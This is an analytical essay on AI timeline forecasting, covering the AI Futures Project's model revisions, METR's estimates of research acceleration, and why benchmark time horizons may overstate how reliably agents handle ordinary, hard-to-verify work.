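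*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes how the AI Futures Project models this loop. In the model, capability depends on effective compute, which combines training compute with better algorithms. The model starts from METR's time horizon trend. Slower growth in compute or staff bends the trend down, and AI help with research bends it up. The forecasters also usually assume that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last, which bends the trend up too. They assume this because an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have no finite horizon.

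The loop has two main parts. AI first takes over more of the coding, so researchers can run experiments sooner, until limited compute for experiments holds them back. AI also improves at what the group calls research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. When its taste matches the best human researcher's and it can fully automate AI research, the group calls it a superhuman AI researcher. The model produces a range of dates by running many simulations with different values for its uncertain quantities, some supported by data and the rest guesses.

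The group has revised its forecasts several times. The milestones differ, so the dates in the table aren't directly comparable.

| Revision | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | A new treatment of how AI speeds up research | Superhuman coder in 2032 at median settings, compared with 2027 to 2028 in the old model |
| April 2026 | Assumed horizon doubling time cut from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved to mid-2028 |
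| August 2026 | Coding speed-up and revenue added as starting points | Slightly earlier dates |
| November 2026 | METR's assessment of research at Anthropic | Superhuman AI researcher likely during 2027 |

The December revision moved the date by three to five years, mostly because of changes to the model rather than new evidence about AI. A detailed model can therefore have a large error that its simulations don't include.

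The August change addressed a weakness in using time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained that nobody knows what horizon an AI would need to replace all of a company's programmers, so they preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding. They assumed that $u - 1$ grows exponentially, where $u$ is the speed-up. Kokotajlo's median values were a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months for $u - 1$, and a speed-up of 20 at full automation. $u - 1$ then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The full model gives earlier dates if the growth rate rises over time.

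In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the roughly twofold acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. (On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is $2^{0.8}$, or 1.74.) Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

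They responded by keeping only the simulations that matched the new figure, much as the two-trend mixture is updated. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in the remaining simulations was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later, because this implied slower growth in between. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the forecasters concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that an AI able to outperform top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

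Keeping only the matching simulations treats 1.7 as an exact measurement. METR reported that much of the evidence behind its assessment had several plausible interpretations. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's benchmark estimate of 1.9 ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included all developers. Suppose METR's finding was five times as likely if AI's contribution was at least 1.7 as it was if the contribution was smaller. A 4% probability that the contribution was at least 1.7 would then rise to 17%. For that probability to reach 50%, the finding would have to be 24 times as likely.

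The forecasters could reasonably have gone further, since such a surprising result also suggests that the model itself was wrong. But they couldn't say with confidence which part had failed, and filtering doesn't change the model's equations.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026), who had earlier written an explainer largely confirming METR's findings, argues that this was a false alarm, or at least an overreaction. His main objection is that METR didn't rule out compute for experiments as a cause. If Anthropic had twice as much experiment compute as the old trend implied, a model by Greenblatt gives 1.24 times faster progress even if AI helped no more than before. Anthropic also had good reason to buy more compute, because more productive researchers can make use of more experiments.

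He also doubts the productivity figures. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported that AI made their work up to 12 times as fast. By his calculation, even a sevenfold gain would mean the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. OpenAI asked its researchers directly about such trade-offs, and their answers imply a gain of about 1.3 times, enough to speed up overall progress by 10% to 12%. That survey compared the best models with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI, so it probably leaves out some of the benefit, and Tadepalli expects the true effect to be larger.

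Multiplying his two figures gives progress about 1.4 times as fast, still short of METR's central estimate of 1.9. His argument therefore weakens the case for a strong feedback loop but doesn't explain all of the acceleration. It also shows that even when progress really has sped up, a driver-based model can project feedback that doesn't exist if the forecaster credits the wrong driver.

A jump could also be part of the explanation. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted Anthropic's scores and found that they fit well with a sudden rise when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. This is one forum user's fit to a handful of models. If the jump is real, an intercept correction would account for it, while treating the whole rise as a steeper slope would make the forecast too high.

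### Judgment and wider tails

Forecasters usually adjust a model's output before publishing it. In December 2025, Eli Lifland moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. He also moved the date by which he was 90% confident one would exist from 2062 to 2085. He had made a similar adjustment to an earlier model, which he thought had been right. This time, the next large surprise pointed to earlier dates. Allowing for unknown errors should widen a range in both directions, but people often shift the whole range to correct for the error they remember best.

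Ranges can also be too narrow at the top. If Cotra's January forecast followed a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, her percentiles imply about a 1% chance of a horizon above 100 hours. By March, she expected the horizon to exceed 100 hours. The equal mixture of two trends gives only a slightly higher chance, just under 2%, because both trends come from past growth.

Forecasters can reserve some probability for growth faster than any seen so far. For example, they might shift 10% of the mixture's weight to a two-month doubling time, which would produce a horizon of about 450 hours by the end of the year. The median forecast would then rise only from 29 hours to 33, but the chance of exceeding 100 hours would rise to about 12%.

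A logarithmic score, which rewards forecasters according to the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, can measure the tradeoff in widening a forecast. On the question of whether the horizon passes 100 hours, the wider forecast loses 0.1 points if the horizon stays below that level and gains 1.9 if it passes. The wider forecast therefore has the better expected score if the true chance of passing is above about 5%. Nobody can calculate that chance from past scores, so the 10% remains a judgment.

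The right balance between slow reactions and false alarms depends on how people will use the forecast. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to decide in advance which events should make them reconsider their plans, such as an AI completing a several-week software project on its own, or AI systems automating more than half of AI research. They also recommend monitoring for sudden changes, since annual reviews could be too slow.

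Costs can set the trigger as well. If acting on a false alarm costs $c$ and missing a real break costs $L$, acting is worthwhile once the probability of a break exceeds

$$\frac{c}{c + L}$$

If missing a break would be four times as harmful as a false alarm, a planner should act once the probability of a break reaches 20%. A planner who put it at 50% in January 2026 should therefore already have acted. If a false alarm would be four times as harmful as a missed break, the threshold rises to 80%, and the 56% estimate after the February result should not have changed the plan.

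## Where do the faster trends overstate what AI can do?

The faster trends overstate how well AI does ordinary work, especially work that nobody can check quickly. They come almost entirely from tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Inside OpenAI and Google, AI agents seem to reach 80% reliability only on tasks that take about ten minutes, while benchmark trends suggest several hours. A forecaster who steepens the trend line to correct for past underestimates can therefore overestimate what AI can do in most real jobs.

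### Time horizons inside OpenAI and Google

Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark trends with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents affect the company's research, looking at how much researchers use them, what they cost relative to human labour, and outputs such as experiments and lines of code. The agents were working on real tasks from researchers, not tests. Google's figures come from the release of its Gemini 4 Argon model, and Naam thinks Google is only starting to match OpenAI's level of detail.

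Naam used a model's ECI score to estimate the 80% time horizon METR would measure for it, then divided that estimate by the company's internal figure.

| Source of the longer horizon | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's |
|---|---|---|
| ECI score of a matching model | 33 | 41 |
| The original AI 2027 scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Best ECI score on 1 September 2026 (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |

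Dividing 26.7 hours by the multiples in the last row gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google.

The 26.7-hour horizon is probably too high. METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared in April. To reach 26.7 hours by September, the horizon would have to double more than three times in five months. At METR's latest growth rate, there would be between one and two doublings in that time. Still, the horizon METR measured is about 15 times OpenAI's figure and 21 times Google's.

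Another OpenAI result is consistent with the 12-minute figure. Agents finish 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). If both figures describe the same kind of tasks, a METR-style curve through them has a 50% horizon of about two hours. An agent can finish nearly half of its three-hour tasks and still fail too many half-hour tasks to be 80% reliable.

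eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that people had to step in at least once on more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. OpenAI's experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company had also added a lot of compute, so agents may not account for the whole increase. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Google has automated some parts of the work, but people remain involved.

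Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. But four months is a short period, in which a horizon would only slightly more than double at METR's latest rate. Researchers may also give agents harder tasks as they improve, which would hold the success rate down.

### Three objections

In an addendum, Naam considers the objections that the ECI might be the wrong measure, that Anthropic might be far ahead, and that some of the internal tasks might be impossible.

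The ECI is a rough way to estimate a time horizon. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives that model 166 overall, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software. At five points per doubling, the mathematics score implies a horizon 2.3 times as long as the software score does. The human times behind METR's horizons are also uncertain, by a factor of 2.3 if the error is consistent, according to ErnestScribbler. If both errors were that large and inflated the estimate, correcting them would reduce Naam's 33 to about 6. So the ECI could account for much of the gap, but probably not all of it.

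Some evidence supports the second objection. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Because progress also depends on compute for experiments and training, she estimates that AI must be making researchers' labour about ten times as productive. Agents that were reliable only on ten-minute tasks would struggle to do that. But her figure is very uncertain, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the overall speed-up between about 1.3 and 3 times. Anthropic hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's.

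Even if Anthropic is ahead of other developers, that wouldn't explain the first row of the table, which compares the internal results with models of matching ability. Any lead also seems too small to explain a 33-fold gap, which is five doublings, or 18 months at METR's latest rate. In October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared the top ECI score, and Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Anthropic may have better models that it hasn't released, but an 18-month lead would be surprising.

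A researcher might give an agent an impossible task, such as reproducing a result that was a fluke or fixing a problem using data that no longer exists, but benchmark designers try to remove such tasks. When METR enlarged its suite, it dropped 15 tasks and modified 53, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or a model could easily cheat.

Suppose a share $q$ of tasks is impossible at every length. The success rate is then

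$$(1-q)\,\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

For an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours on possible tasks and $\beta = 1$, the measured horizons would be as follows.

| Share of impossible tasks | Measured 80% horizon | Measured 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 hours | 8 hours |
| 10% | 1 hour | 6.4 hours |
| 15% | 30 minutes | 5.6 hours |
| 18% | 12 minutes | 5.1 hours |
| 20% | None | 4.8 hours |

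If 18% of the tasks are impossible, an agent with a two-hour horizon looks like one with a 12-minute horizon. A ratio of 33 at 80% success is therefore weak evidence about ability unless we know how many of the tasks a person could have finished.

Impossible tasks affect the 50% horizon much less than the 80% horizon, but the 50% estimates also differ. METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February, six times the two hours that OpenAI's later figures suggest. With the same curve, more than 40% of tasks would have to be impossible to produce a sixfold gap, and then the model couldn't reach 80% success at any task length. Impossible tasks could explain this gap only if they were much more common among long tasks than short ones, which is plausible but would need data.

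Familiarity probably explains part of the rest. An OpenAI researcher who knows the code might take 12 minutes to fix a bug that would take a newly hired contractor an hour. If OpenAI bases its estimates on people like the researcher, while METR bases its human times on people new to each task, OpenAI's estimate for the same work will be shorter.

Together, these objections make 33 and 41 poor estimates of how much benchmarks exaggerate ability. The gap is probably several times at 50% reliability and larger at 80%. But failures on badly specified or impossible tasks still matter to someone who wants to know how much work an agent will finish.

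### Tasks that need judgment

METR's usual tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify, unlike much of what people do at work, according to Understanding AI. In their November update, Kinniment and colleagues also looked at abilities that matter for automating AI research and included tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America describes two of these tasks.

In one task, models had to design new tests of AI capability. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Designing such tests is close to METR's daily work, so the researchers knew what a useful one looks like. No program can score a test designer's decisions about which question is worth asking, how a model might cheat, and whether a high score would mean anything.

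In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, but said a fuller understanding would take much more work. Two tasks can show that a weakness exists, but not how common it is or how fast it is shrinking.

Epoch AI found a milder version of the same weakness when it tested models on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models 11 tasks drawn from work the institute does regularly, such as graphic design, planning research projects and drafting short articles. The models had to gather context and use tools, and the researchers graded the results by the standards they apply to staff. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

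The 65% figure is the share of the marking scheme that the models satisfied, so it doesn't mean that 65% of the work was ready to use. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) later tested newer models, including the two at the top of the ECI, and none met the employee standard. Eleven tasks from one research institute are a narrow sample, but they show that a model can lead the index that forecasters extrapolate without being able to replace the people who maintain it.

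### Why the gains gather in mathematics and programming

A quick automatic check helps at three stages: when developers train a model, when people use it, and when testers measure it.

Reinforcement learning needs a grade for every attempt. Grading a million attempts costs $1,000 if each can be checked by running a program's tests for a tenth of a cent, but $100 million if an expert has to spend an hour on each at $100 an hour. It may also take a year to find out whether a new research direction was a good choice, and in that time a coding model can learn from millions of finished attempts.

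Inaccurate marks slow learning further. If a marker judges each answer correctly with probability $a$, good answers are rewarded more often than bad ones by only $2a-1$, and the number of marks needed for an equally clear signal grows roughly as

$$\frac{1}{(2a-1)^2}$$

If mistakes are random, a marker who is right 90% of the time needs to give about 1.6 times as many marks as a perfect one, and one who is right 60% of the time needs to give 25 times as many. But if experts consistently prefer confident answers, more marks will just teach the model to sound confident.

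At answer time, the same check lets an agent tell which attempts have failed, so larger budgets help more.

Because checking takes time, an agent can also be much more useful for one kind of work than another, even if it succeeds equally often at both. Suppose an agent has a 46% chance of completing a task that would take its user three hours. If writing the instructions and checking the result take 20 minutes, delegating saves about an hour on average, even though the agent usually fails. If they take an hour and a half, delegating loses about seven minutes on average.

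Benchmarks also need automatic marking, because people can't mark thousands of runs by hand. Naam calls this a selection bias towards cut-and-dried tasks. Forecasters therefore fit their trend lines to the work where training and larger budgets help most, and the speed-up Epoch AI measured may not extend to other work. Even in programming, automatic tests cover only part of the job. A project's maintainers might reject a patch that passes every test, for example because it is hard to read or lacks documentation.

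### Is open-ended work improving slowly, or just behind?

Todd (2026) argues in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* that people confuse AI being worse at a task with AI improving slowly at it. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check. In his view, verification is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work but take longer, and skills learned on checkable tasks partly carry over to tasks that aren't.

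His most relevant evidence is LMCA, a benchmark from Redwood Research that resembles METR's philosophy task. It compares how experts and models score over 1,000 arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Models have improved steadily for three years, and they would match the experts in the first half of 2028 if the trend since 2023 continues. So models can be below human level, as METR found, and still be catching up quickly. But the 2028 date is itself a trend-based projection, and agreeing with experts about existing arguments is easier than producing a good new one.

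Todd also cites a test of research taste in which models design experiments to improve an outcome, such as how well a fine-tuned model does a task. Better designs get the same result with less compute. Performance began improving faster around the start of 2026. But the test covers only taste that a program can measure, which usually excludes choosing what to study.

Harvey's benchmark of realistic legal tasks is closer to ordinary work. GPT-5.4 couldn't complete any of them in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. That is fast progress, but most of the tasks remain unfinished. Todd accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, though probably still fast.

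Todd's view and Naam's numbers are fairly compatible, because at METR's latest growth rate a 33-fold gap in time horizons amounts to a delay of 18 months, which is about what Todd means by a couple of years. They disagree about whether horizons on real work are also growing at that rate. The 80% horizon would grow from 12 minutes to an eight-hour day in 19 months if it doubled every 3.6 months, and in just over three years if it doubled every seven. Todd has the better evidence that open-ended skills are improving, but most of it comes from benchmarks. Naam's data come from real work but cover too little time to establish a growth rate.

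### Reading a projection

Projections from benchmark trends are most likely to be too low for tasks that a program can check, when someone is willing to pay for a lot of inference compute, and too high for ordinary work at ordinary cost. For example, a line fitted to coding scores might give too late a date for when agents will find serious security flaws, and too early a date for when they can take over a researcher's planning.

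Forecasting is harder for tasks with either a large inference budget or easily checked results, but not both. A large budget may do little for a research plan if nobody can tell which of 50 drafts is best. Performance on a checkable task with a small budget should stay closer to the trend, since most benchmark scores come from such tests.

Companies could test this rule by giving one model both benchmark tasks and a random sample of their staff's work, with the same people estimating how long each task takes. If the rule is right, the gap between the model's horizons on the two sets should shrink when the comparison includes only work with automatic checks. Raising the token budget should also help more on tasks with automatic checks than on the rest.

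Random sampling matters because staff now choose what to delegate. Having people attempt some of the tasks that agents fail would also show how many were impossible. To measure growth, a company could give each new model the same private set of workplace tasks. OpenAI's success rates can change when researchers change what they ask for, and a fixed set would remove that problem.

The results should include 50% and 80% time horizons, total cost, and the time people spend instructing agents, checking their work and fixing it. If this time stays constant while agents take on longer tasks, the benchmark trend carries over to ordinary work. If it grows in proportion to task length, longer horizons will save people much less time than the trend implies.
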